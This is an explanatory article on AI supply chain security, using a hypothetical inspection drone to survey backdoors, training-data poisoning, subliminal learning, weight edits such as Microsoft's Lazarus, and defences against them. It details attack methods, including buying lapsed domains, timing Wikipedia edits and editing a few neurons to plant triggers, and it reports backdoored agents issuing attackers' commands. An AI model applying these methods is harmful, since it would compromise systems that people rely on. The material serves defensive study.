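# Supply chain security for AI: protecting models and data against backdoors, poisoning and extraction

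## What is the AI supply chain, and what can go wrong in it?

The AI supply chain is all the data, models, software, hardware and services that organisations use to build and run an AI system, together with their suppliers. Suppliers include companies that sell training images, laboratories that develop models, websites that distribute them (model hubs), cloud hosts, and integrators that assemble the finished system. Training a capable model takes large datasets, long computation and specialist staff, and most organisations buy in at least one of these.

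The centre of the chain is the model, a mathematical function with up to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program shows the model many examples and adjusts the weights until the model's answers fit the examples. The resulting behaviour depends on the data, the training procedure and everyone who had access to either, and nobody writes it down as instructions.

Supply chain security is an old concern in software and electronics. It now extends to trained models because they are built into physical products such as vehicles, medical devices and industrial equipment, often by manufacturers that did not train them. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the field its standard example of the risk. A road-sign classifier reads ordinary signs correctly but mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it carries a marking chosen by the attacker. A self-driving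 car might then cross an intersection without stopping. This kind of hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the marking is its trigger.

### The supply chain of a drone's vision model

A hypothetical company makes inspection drones. Each drone carries a camera and an object detector, a model that draws a labeled box around every person, vehicle and power line in view. The flight software relies on those boxes to keep the drone away from people.

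The manufacturer starts by buying labelled aerial photographs. The data vendor chooses the pictures, and an annotation firm working for the vendor chooses the labels. The manufacturer then downloads a base model, a general vision network that already recognises edges, textures and common objects. The model's developer controlled its training, and the model hub controls which file the manufacturer receives.

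Next, a contractor fine-tunes the base model, which means training it further on the purchased photographs. The contractor controls the code, the settings and the random numbers that training uses, while a cloud host controls the machines. This step produces a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights at one moment.

The checkpoint is too large for the drone's processor, so an integrator packages it. Packaging usually includes quantisation, which replaces the 32-bit numbers in the model with 8-bit or 4-bit ones. Finally, the manufacturer's production line installs the packaged file in each drone. An update server can replace the file later, so whoever controls that server can change the model in every drone already sold.

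A fault can pass through several of these steps. Gu and colleagues distinguish users who outsource training from users who download a base model and adapt it, and the drone manufacturer does both. To test the downloading case, they built a backdoored classifier for US road signs and retrained it on Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user would. When the trigger was in the picture, the retrained classifier's accuracy still fell by 25% on average. Packaging adds another risk. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report that attackers can exploit common quantisation methods so that a language model looks benign at full precision but turns harmful once someone compresses it. This result does not show whether the same attack would work on a drone's detector.

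The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) notes that different teams typically handle each stage of a language model's development and keep the model in separate storage between stages. It also notes that the number of parties makes it hard to determine who is responsible for a failure.

### Six components and the questions to ask about them

The most widely endorsed guidance on AI supply chain risks is *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). Australia's cyber agency first published it in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026 with its counterparts in Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance divides the supply chain into six components and lists key questions a buyer can ask a vendor. The table paraphrases the main questions and applies them to the drone.

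| Component | In the drone example | Question for the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Purchased photographs and their labels | Where do the data come from, and how do you ensure that nobody has tampered with them? |
| Models | The base model and the fine-tuned checkpoint | How do you verify that nobody has modified a saved model or hidden malware in it? |
| Software | Training framework, code libraries, packaging tools | How do you keep software and its dependencies from introducing vulnerabilities? |
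| Infrastructure | Storage, networks, the update server | How do you limit the openings that infrastructure gives an attacker? |
| Hardware | Training processors, the drone's own chip | How do you limit the openings that hardware gives an attacker? |
| Third-party services | The fine-tuning contractor, the cloud host | How do you avoid risk from another company's poor security? |

The divisions are partly a matter of convention. A cloud host belongs under both infrastructure and services, and the Coalition for Secure AI uses only four components (data, model, application and infrastructure). The questions are sensible, but the vendor supplies the answers, and a dishonest vendor can sound as reassuring as an honest one. The March revision went partly beyond these questions by adding advice to quarantine and test outside data before use, and to run performance tests on models.

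### Integrity, confidentiality and the attacks on them

Integrity means a component is what its makers intended and does what its users expect. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as forcing an AI system to perform against its intended objectives and produce outputs that suit the attacker. Confidentiality means only authorised people can see or copy something. Researchers studying attacks on machine learning often call this "privacy", even when the secret is a company's model rather than a person's data.

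Data poisoning is an attack on integrity in which someone deliberately inserts or alters training data to change what a model learns. Poisoned photographs might make the drone's detector worse at everything, make it wrong about one particular vehicle, or plant a backdoor. Poisoning is only one method of planting a backdoor. An attacker can also edit the weights in a saved checkpoint, without touching the data.

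Two further attacks threaten the model's confidentiality. In model extraction, an attacker sends the model many inputs, collects the answers, and uses them to reproduce its weights or abilities without access to its files. Weight theft means copying the files. A rival who buys a drone and copies the model from its memory commits weight theft, while one who can only submit pictures to the manufacturer's online demonstration has to attempt extraction. Encrypting the stored file hinders theft but not extraction, which uses only the answers that any customer can get. Attackers can also sometimes recover parts of the training data from a model's answers.

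### How to define and measure a backdoor

Let *f* be the model, *x* an ordinary input and *t* the trigger, and write *x* + *t* for the same input with the trigger in it. The model has a backdoor if, for nearly every *x*,

*f*(*x*) = the normal answer, and *f*(*x* + *t*) = *a*,

where *a* is the answer that the attacker wants. The normal answer is the one that an honestly trained model would give. The plus sign is shorthand, since a trigger can be a mark on an object, a faint change across the whole picture, or a condition such as a date.

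Gu and colleagues derive the two halves of this definition from the attacker's position. The user will test the delivered model on held-out examples and reject it if its accuracy falls below a target. The second half of the definition matters only if the model passes this test, which uses data the attacker has never seen. For the same reason, Vassilev and colleagues point out, the trigger has to be rare in normal operation, or users would grow suspicious.

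The output the attacker wants depends on the task. In an object detector such as the drone's, a trigger can make the model miss objects, mislabel them, or detect objects that are not there. *BadDet+* (2026) traces these variants to an earlier attack named BadDet.

Each half of the definition has its own measure. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, state them as probabilities over a set of test inputs, where *y* is the correct label:

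- Clean accuracy = Pr[*f*(*x*) = *y*], the share of untouched inputs that the model labels correctly.
- Attack success rate = Pr[*f*(*x* + *t*) = *a*], the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants.

For an object detector, a standard score for finding and labelling objects replaces clean accuracy, and the attack success rate is the share of pictures with the trigger in which the intended misbehaviour occurs.

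Attack success rate and clean accuracy are of little use separately. A broken model that answers *a* to everything has an attack success rate of 100%, but it poses no threat because it would fail the first accuracy test. Clean accuracy can be equally high in models with and without a backdoor. The attack success rate also needs a baseline. If *a* is the correct answer for a tenth of the test pictures, a flawless model without a backdoor scores about 10%, and a large enough sticker will cause any model to make mistakes.

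A buyer such as the drone manufacturer can measure clean accuracy with a few thousand photographs of its own, but it can't measure the attack success rate without the trigger, which only the attacker knows. The published rates come from experiments in which researchers planted the backdoor themselves. These rates may be higher than an attacker would achieve in practice. *BadDet+* cites findings that artificial triggers of the BadDet kind carry over poorly to physical objects such as traffic signs.

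### Four adversaries

An outsider, who has no role in the supply chain, might place altered pictures on websites from which the data vendor collects, or swap a file during download. A compromised subcontractor is a legitimate participant, such as the annotation firm, whose systems an attacker has taken over. Its deliveries still arrive through the usual channel with the usual paperwork. An insider works for a supplier and has authorised access. The Coalition for Secure AI describes an employee who exploits careless storage permissions or weak signing to alter stored weights, compromising many applications built on them. The last adversary is a supplier that deliberately sells a model with a backdoor.

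A check that catches tampering by an outsider can be useless against the supplier. Suppose the fine-tuning contractor publishes a hash of its checkpoint, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes, and adds a digital signature, a cryptographic proof that the holder of the contractor's key approved the file. If an outsider swaps the file in transit, the check fails and the manufacturer notices. If an insider alters the weights before signing, or the contractor plants a backdoor on purpose, the check succeeds, because it shows only that the file is the one the contractor signed. Internal controls, such as requiring two people to approve each change, can catch a lone insider, but the supplier's management runs them, so they can't be relied on if the supplier itself is malicious.

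Testing the delivered model avoids relying on the supplier's word, but it may miss a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The bank checks the model on past applications and finds it as accurate as promised. But such spot checks will miss odd behaviour on rare inputs. The company could have built the model so that a tiny change to any application secures approval, and could then sell that change to applicants.

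They also prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that even better tests can fail to detect a backdoor. One construction can add a backdoor to any classifier. A tester who can only query the original and altered models, and who lacks the secret key, cannot feasibly find any input on which they differ. A second construction works only for certain simple models, including networks with one hidden layer, but its backdoor is undetectable even to a tester who has all the weights and the training data. Here the dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

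Vassilev and colleagues describe these backdoors as undetectable in the information-theoretic sense, which is too strong because the proofs assume a tester with limited computing power. A later paper, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), drops this assumption for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* input numbers into *m*. No test of the weights, however much computation it uses, can distinguish the backdoored network from an honest one with an advantage much above √(*m*/*n*), up to logarithmic factors. The backdoor lets the trainer take any input and produce a quite different one to which the network responds in almost the same way. Such pairs exist in the honest network too, but only the dishonest trainer knows how to find them in a feasible time.

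The theorem applies only if the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances by much and the inputs are whole numbers in a bounded range. Pixel values meet the second condition, but a typical object detector learns its first layer instead of fixing it at random, so the theorem does not cover the drone's model as it stands. These proofs show what a supplier could do with particular designs, but they are not evidence that any supplier has done it.

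### Why nobody can review a model as they review source code

A buyer who distrusts a software supplier can ask for the source code and read it. A backdoor in source code has to be written as an instruction, such as "if the trigger is present, return *a*". It may be well disguised, but a reviewer can in principle find it, see when it was added and ask who wrote it.

A neural network stores what it has learned across all its weights, as the Coalition for Secure AI stresses, so a reviewer can't look for a backdoor in one particular place in the file, as they could for a malicious line of code. Gu and colleagues show how an attacker can exploit this. A reviewer would notice a second, smaller network added to detect the trigger and override the main one. The user also normally fixes the architecture (the number and arrangement of layers), so the attacker trains the one permitted network both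 to do its normal task and to respond to the trigger. The backdoored file then has the same layers and number of weights as a clean one, and only the values differ.

Comparing versions, a routine technique in software review, does not help the reviewer either. Ordinary fine-tuning can change weights throughout the network, so even an honest contractor's model would show a long list of changes. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit weights in the way they can often audit open-source software. Even if the drone manufacturer found a reliable way to inspect the contractor's checkpoint, it would have to repeat the inspection after packaging, because quantisation changes the weights again.

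## How can suppliers keep poisoned data out of training?

Nobody can find a backdoor by reading a network's weights, so suppliers have good reason to stop poisoned data before training begins. With a small dataset, this is close to ordinary quality control, and the drone manufacturer could have two people look at every photograph it buys. But a large language model is trained on far more text than any staff could read.

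### Where poisoned data enters

The web is the largest entry point. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and every user downloads the pictures again, so a page can change after the maintainer has indexed it. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes the same weakness in any outside source. A data vendor may change how it cleans its data, or a crawling service may change its rules for removing duplicates, without giving the buyer a new version number. The change enters the buyer's dataset unnoticed unless the buyer recorded the state of the source when collecting the data.

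Attackers can also poison training data through purchased or crowdsourced labels. An annotator can mislabel one kind of object in the drone's data without altering any photographs. The labels also depend on who the annotators were, what instructions they had and how the firm settled disagreements, and a buyer rarely sees any of this.

User feedback is easy to overlook as a source of poisoned data. Suppliers log requests, answers and ratings from systems in use and include some of these records in later fine-tuning, so anyone with an account can add a small amount of training data.

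Finally, suppliers train models on text that other models wrote. Faults in the model that wrote the text can pass to the model trained on it, sometimes even when the text looks harmless.

### Poisoning by web page

Hundreds of papers had studied what poisoned data could do to a model, but most assumed that the attacker could get it into the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) checked that assumption for ten datasets whose users download each picture from its original address. When a domain's owner stops paying for it, someone else can buy it and decide what the old addresses return. At 2023 prices, $60 worth of lapsed domains would have given an attacker control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million captioned images each.

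A share that small can be enough to poison a model. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures in a private copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image-recognition model on the result. The attack succeeded 60% of the time in making the model give a chosen picture the wrong label the attacker wanted. They also bought a few lapsed domains, logged the visitors without serving any pictures, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

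Wikipedia is also vulnerable, because training datasets draw on periodic snapshots of it and the snapshot schedule was predictable. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edit records that well-timed edits could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. An attacker would reach fewer articles in practice, because the estimate leaves out Wikipedia's rate limits and bans.

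They checked LAION-400M and one smaller dataset for signs that someone had already bought domains for this purpose, and found none. The joint guidance on AI supply chain risks, which New Zealand's NCSC publishes as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, now states that adversaries are poisoning training data. It cites other joint reporting but describes no particular case.

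The proposed remedy for changed pages was to publish a hash of every picture along with its address, so that a downloader can discard any picture that no longer matches. Maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted this. The check also discards harmless pictures, because a hash changes even when a website only resizes the picture. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. Perceptual hashes ignore small changes, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture that passes the check.

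For Wikipedia, the paper proposed saving articles in random order over a longer period, or holding back each snapshot while trusted moderators correct it. It estimated that extending the correction period from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Neither change catches an edit that looks valid to a human reader. General web crawls are harder to protect because they have no moderators and no agreed original to compare against.

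### How many poisoned documents are enough

In October 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training text. Earlier studies of language models usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage, such as 0.1%. Large models would be relatively safe under that assumption, because the attacker would have to poison an enormous amount of text.

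Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The models had 600 million to 13 billion weights, and the larger ones received proportionally more text, about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight in the standard runs. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

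The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues judged success by how much the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant visibly broken text, and the rise in the poisoned models exceeded 200.

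The pattern also held in smaller experiments. A second backdoor made an existing model switch from English to German, and its success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. In fine-tuning, the researchers taught an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when it saw a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

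Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to leak data. The largest model tested was also far smaller than those now in commercial use. Souly and colleagues did not test whether such backdoors survive realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, but they found that more training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

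A later experiment provides partial evidence on whether backdoors survive post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the text poisoned. They then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor, which made the agent run a harmful command, survived. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks.

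This does not confirm that a few hundred documents would be enough. In a training set of 100 billion tokens, 0.1% is 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times what the 250 documents contained. Hu and colleagues also tried lower rates, and the attack on the largest model still occasionally succeeded at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the 2025 study. But all three models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot show whether success depends on the amount of poisoned text or on its share of the training data.

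Larger models seem easier to backdoor during fine-tuning as well. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a reliable backdoor required 23 poisoned examples in a 1.5-billion-parameter model but only 15 in a 7-billion-parameter model. The second figure comes from just three training runs, so the exact numbers are not reliable.

Percentages do matter when the attacker wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained poisoned and clean language models in matched pairs and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase Δ roughly followed a power law in the poisoned share ε of the training text:

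Δ ≈ *C* ε<sup>*a*</sup>.

They prove that *a* should normally be 2 if the training objective varies smoothly with ε around a well-defined best solution. Halving the poisoned share would then cut the damage to a quarter. The measured value of *a* was not a whole number, and both *a* and *C* changed with model size and training time. A supplier who removes some of the poison always reduces this general damage, but may do little to stop a backdoor unless the number of remaining poisoned documents falls below what the attack needs.

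### Data written by other models

Reading the data may not help at all when a model wrote them. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data unrelated to it. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the basic experiment. The researchers tell a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and then have it continue lists of random numbers. A filter discards everything except properly formatted numbers. A "student" model trained on 10,000 of these lists then tends to name the teacher's animal as its favourite.

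The replication confirmed the effect, though results varied. In one test with the Qwen model, the share of answers naming a chosen politician rose from about 0.06% to 78%. The effect was smaller in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, and for a few animals the preference fell. Van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to distinguish one teacher's number lists from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so a filter of this kind would have had almost nothing to detect.

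Cloud and colleagues found that the effect requires the student to start from the same base model as the teacher or a very similar one. The usual explanation is that imitating the teacher moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, which transfers the preference only if both models store it the same way. The replication did not test this requirement, because every student in it started from its teacher's base model.

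Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depends on further conditions. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, called an adapter. The effect was strongest with medium-sized adapters and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the student's system prompt, or standing instructions. One student named the wolf in 8.9% of answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but in only 12.9% when the test used none. Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unstable way to transmit behaviour. However, some of the original results came from OpenAI models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders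 cannot check whether the same explanation applies to those results.

Relying on this fragility against a deliberate attacker would be unwise. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a poisoning attack, adapted from subliminal learning, that reportedly works whichever model wrote the data and whichever model trains on them. The attack survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. Suppliers can still guard against accidental transfer with little effort by recording which model wrote each example and avoiding teachers that share a base model with the student, but the paper recommends examining the trained model as well.

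### Choosing, freezing and quarantining data

The simplest defence is to choose sources carefully. New Zealand's NCSC and its partners say that avoiding unknown sources can be effective. An earlier document, *AI Data Security*, gives fuller advice. The US National Security Agency released it on 22 May 2025 with two other US agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It identifies three risks: compromised data supply chains, deliberately poisoned data, and drift (the gradual change in real-world data after training).

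The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems*, summarises its ten recommendations. Three deal directly with where data come from and whether anyone has changed them:

- Use trusted sources, and keep a signed record of how the data were obtained and every later change, in a log that nobody can rewrite.
- Check hashes whenever data move or go into storage.
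- Sign each revision digitally.

The other seven cover trusted computing infrastructure, access controls, encryption, secure storage, privacy techniques, deletion and regular risk assessments. They mostly protect data that the supplier already holds, and do little about poisoned data that arrived in a normal delivery. The document also advises buyers to require data providers to certify formally that their data are free from compromise. The buyer can enforce this in a contract, but the provider may not know that its data are poisoned.

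A source's reputation is also a poor guide to individual items. Wikipedia is reputable but can contain malicious edits, and a lapsed domain keeps its previous owner's reputation when someone else buys it. Strict selection can remove most of the data. A drone manufacturer can get its images from one vetted photographic agency, but the developer of a large language model can't get enough text that way.

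Once the supplier has chosen its data, it can freeze them by saving a snapshot with a hash for every item, so that later training runs use the same data and an investigator can return to them if something goes wrong. An outsider with the same snapshot can recompute the hashes, but this does not prove that the supplier trained on it. Freezing also preserves any poison already in the data, and checking the hashes will not reveal it.

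New Zealand's NCSC and its partners advise suppliers to quarantine outside data by storing it on isolated systems, scanning it automatically and admitting it only after it passes. This is a good defence against malware and badly damaged files. Waiting may also help, because it gives the source time to discover and report a problem. But scans can reject only what they can detect, and they may miss a poisoned document written in ordinary, clear prose.

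Deduplication, the removal of identical and nearly identical items, makes training more efficient and limits an attacker who posts the same text many times. But it misses poisoned text that varies. Hu and colleagues used a language model to write their poisoned documents on thousands of topics and in dozens of styles, which would leave few near-copies to remove. Deduplication can also conflict with another defence. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so a supplier using this test has to count the copies before deleting them.

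### Filters based on a model's internal representations

Poisoned items that look normal to a person may still produce unusual activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a network computes as it processes an input. Inputs that the network treats alike usually have similar activations. Suppose an annotator has labelled some photographs of people as vehicles. A detector trained on these data may classify both these photographs and those of real vehicles as "vehicle" but process the two groups differently, and this difference can show in the activations.

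Two well-known filters use this idea. The method called spectral signatures takes all the examples with one label, computes their average activation μ, and finds the direction *v* in which the activations vary most. Each example with activation *h* gets the score

*s* = ((*h* − μ) · *v*)²,

and the supplier removes the examples with the highest scores. Activation clustering instead divides the examples with each label into two groups and flags a group that is suspiciously small or distinct. In both cases the supplier first has to train a model on the suspect data, then clean the data and train again.

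Both filters work best when there are enough poisoned examples to form a visible group. A few may not affect the main direction of variation or form their own cluster, and an attacker who knows the method can try to make poisoned examples resemble clean ones. Clean data can also look suspicious if it is rare. If only 1% of the drone's photographs show snow, a filter may remove them and leave the drone worse at flying in winter. Both filters also compare examples that share a label, and the web text used to train language models has no such labels.

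Influence tracing works backwards from a bad output. In its simplest form, the influence of a training example *z* is

the probability of the bad output after training on all the data − its probability after training on everything except *z*.

Calculating exactly how much each training example contributed to a bad output would require a new training run for every example, so practical methods estimate it from how strongly each example pushes the model's weights toward that output.

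The method can help an investigator find the source of a known fault if the supplier kept the training data. It can't easily prevent a fault, because the supplier needs a bad output to start from, and getting one from a backdoored model normally requires knowing the trigger. The method can also miss poisoned documents that are redundant. If 250 documents plant a backdoor and 249 would have done so equally well, each has an influence close to zero by this definition. The investigator would have to remove many of them together to see any effect, without knowing in advance which ones belong together.

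### Why accurate filters still struggle

Even a very accurate filter works poorly when poison is as rare as it is in web text. The table applies a hypothetical filter, which catches 90% of poisoned items and wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean ones, to a billion web documents and to a hypothetical set of 50,000 purchased drone photographs, with 250 poisoned items in each set.

| | Web documents | Drone photographs |
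|---|---|---|
| Total items | 1,000,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Poisoned items flagged | 225 | 225 |
| Clean items flagged | about 1,000,000 | about 50 |
| Share of flagged items that are poisoned | 0.02% | 82% |
| Poisoned items left | 25 | 25 |

The filter is excellent on the photographs, and a person could check everything it flags in an afternoon. For the web documents, a reviewer would have to read about 4,400 flagged items to find one poisoned one. Reviewing all the flagged documents at a minute each would take more than eight years of full-time work.

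The supplier could instead delete everything the filter flags. This removes only 0.1% of the documents, which is acceptable if the false alarms are spread evenly across the corpus. But they may not be, and Carlini and colleagues cite a warning from other researchers that careless filtering tends to erase material about marginalised groups.

The remaining 25 documents are probably too few for the gibberish backdoor, since Souly and colleagues found that even 100 failed. But an attacker who expects the filter can post 2,500 documents, and 250 would get through. A filter with 90% recall therefore helps by forcing the attacker to post about ten times as many documents, but it falls far short of preventing the attack. This estimate assumes that the attacker can't test documents against a copy of the filter and post only the ones that pass.

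### Partition-and-vote training

A supplier can also accept that some poison will get through and limit its effect. Levine and Feizi developed deep partition aggregation for this purpose. The supplier uses a hash of each training example to assign it to one of *k* groups, trains a separate model on each group, and labels each new input with the label that gets the most votes from the *k* models.

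An example's group depends only on its own content, so adding a poisoned example does not move any of the others. It changes one group, and therefore one model and at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winning label to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the winner has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up *n*₂, then *r* added examples cannot change the answer as long as

2*r* < *n*₁ − *n*₂.

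The same holds for deleted examples. Altering an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, because the altered version may belong to a different group.

Suppose the manufacturer trains 1,000 small classifiers to name the object in a photograph. For one picture, 640 vote "person", 280 vote "vehicle" and 80 vote "background". The lead is 360 votes, so 179 poisoned photographs could at most narrow the result to 461 against 459. One more could produce a tie. Up to 179, the answer stays the same whatever the poisoned photographs contain, and nobody has to detect them. The guarantee applies to each picture separately, and a picture with a close vote has little protection. The guarantee also does not ensure that the original answer was correct.

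The number of models needed rises quickly with the amount of poison. To withstand 250 poisoned examples, the lead must exceed 500 votes, so the supplier needs at least 501 models even if they all agree. Dividing 50,000 photographs among them leaves each with about 100, which is very little to learn from. New Zealand's NCSC and its partners recommend a looser version without the guarantee, in which developers compare models trained on different datasets or subsets and investigate large disagreements. They concede that even this may take too many resources for lower-risk systems.

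The numbers are much worse for large language models. The largest corpus used by Souly and colleagues had 260 billion tokens, which at 20 tokens per weight suits a model with 13 billion weights. Divided into 501 groups, it would give each model about 519 million tokens, enough for only about 26 million weights. The supplier would have to run all 501 of these weak models for every answer. Because the models would write text instead of choosing from a short list of labels, their answers would seldom match closely enough to count as votes.

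Starting every group from the same pretrained model would make the individual models much stronger, but the guarantee would then cover only poison added during fine-tuning, because a backdoor in the shared model could affect all the voters at once. A customer who relies on the guarantee needs to know that the supplier kept the groups separate and what each model started from, and can't learn either from the votes.

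## How do backdoors get into model weights, and how can suppliers prevent it?

Whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor in it, even when starting with clean data. In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues assume that a dishonest trainer can add examples, change the training settings, or write the weights by hand.

### The BadNets road-sign experiment

Gu and colleagues started with 8,612 labelled pictures of US road signs, divided into stop signs, speed limit signs and warning signs. They added doctored copies with a small sticker on the sign and a wrong label, then trained a standard object detector on the mixture. They did this with three sticker designs.

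The three backdoored detectors averaged between 87.1% and 90.2% accuracy on ordinary pictures, compared with 90.0% for a clean one. With the sticker present, they labelled between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs as speed limit signs. An acceptance test based on average accuracy would probably have passed all three. Testing each class separately might have caught one of them, which scored only 76.3% on ordinary speed limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the clean detector. The researchers also put a real sticker on a stop sign near their office, and the detector labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This was a single photograph, so it is weak evidence of how the attack would work on a moving car.

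When the researchers adapted the backdoored US model to Swedish signs, they retrained the final layers from scratch, as a user might, and kept the earlier ones, which recognise general shapes. The adapted model scored 74.9% on ordinary pictures, slightly better than the 72.7% of a model adapted from a clean original. On pictures with the trigger, it scored 61.6%, while the clean model scored 70.2%, so the backdoor had survived in a weaker form.

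The paper's headline figure, a 25% drop in accuracy, comes from a strengthened backdoor. The researchers multiplied the weights leading into neurons (the units that compute each layer's numbers) that were active only when the trigger was present. When they multiplied these weights by 20, accuracy on triggered pictures fell to 45.1%, about 25 percentage points below the honest model. Accuracy on ordinary pictures also fell, to 68.3%, so an attacker who strengthens the backdoor risks failing the acceptance test. The user never retrained the layers containing these neurons, so the experiment does not show what retraining the whole network would have done.

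### Fine-tuning, adapters and merged models

Most companies that want their own language model adapt an existing one. A backdoor can come from the starting checkpoint, the training data, or the contractor who does the work. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that if a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, is built with a poisoned checkpoint or dataset, an attacker's code can end up running on the machine where the agent works. The harm depends on the model's permissions. A coding agent can carry out commands itself, while a backdoored object detector in a drone can only draw wrong bounding boxes, which the flight software may then act on.

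A malware scanner finds nothing in such a model because the file contains no malicious program. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the backdoor as a conditional instruction the model learned. It cites work at Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove such a backdoor.

Adapters, the small add-ons that LoRA fine-tuning produces, make the problem easier to overlook. For each weight matrix *W* that it adapts, LoRA trains two thin matrices *A* and *B*, so that the model computes with

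*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has a typical width of 16, *A* and *B* together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in *W*. Even if a customer verifies the base model's hash, the combined model may have a backdoor that came entirely from the adapter. Once someone adds *BA* to *W* and saves the result, there is no separate adapter left to inspect.

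Merging combines several models that people have fine-tuned from the same base, usually by averaging their weights. If model *i* differs from the base *W*₀ by Δ*ᵢ* and has a share α*ᵢ* in the average, the merged weights are

*W* = *W*₀ + Σ α*ᵢ*Δ*ᵢ*.

When four models are merged equally, a backdoor in one of them therefore contributes at a quarter of its original strength. This may be too weak to work, but an attacker who expects the merge could strengthen the backdoor beforehand, much as Gu and colleagues did. Whoever merges the models also needs to trust every contributor, and contributors on a public model hub may be anonymous.

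### Lazarus and direct edits to weights

An attacker who can edit a checkpoint can add a backdoor without training data or a training run. On 10 November 2026 Microsoft published Lazarus, a technique that adds a backdoor to a working AI agent. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), it requires edits to fewer than ten neurons. The attacker chooses neurons that are almost never active in normal operation and changes their weights so that they respond to a trigger and force the model to output a chosen command.

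TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* describes one test on an agent model with eight billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models have. The agent was repairing a web server and worked normally for three turns. A routine error message then triggered the backdoor, and the agent issued the attacker's command. TechRadar reports that ten neurons were edited, slightly more than in Microsoft's own description.

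The attacker needs write access to the stored weights. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* lists a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system as ways to get it, so a company's own models are exposed as well as those it downloads. For the drone manufacturer, the people who could make such an edit range from the fine-tuning contractor to the operators of the update server. According to *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the attack takes no more computing power than running the model. The article adds that Microsoft is preparing defences for its model platform, Foundry, including checks on where models come from, a restriction to trusted publishers, and digital signatures.

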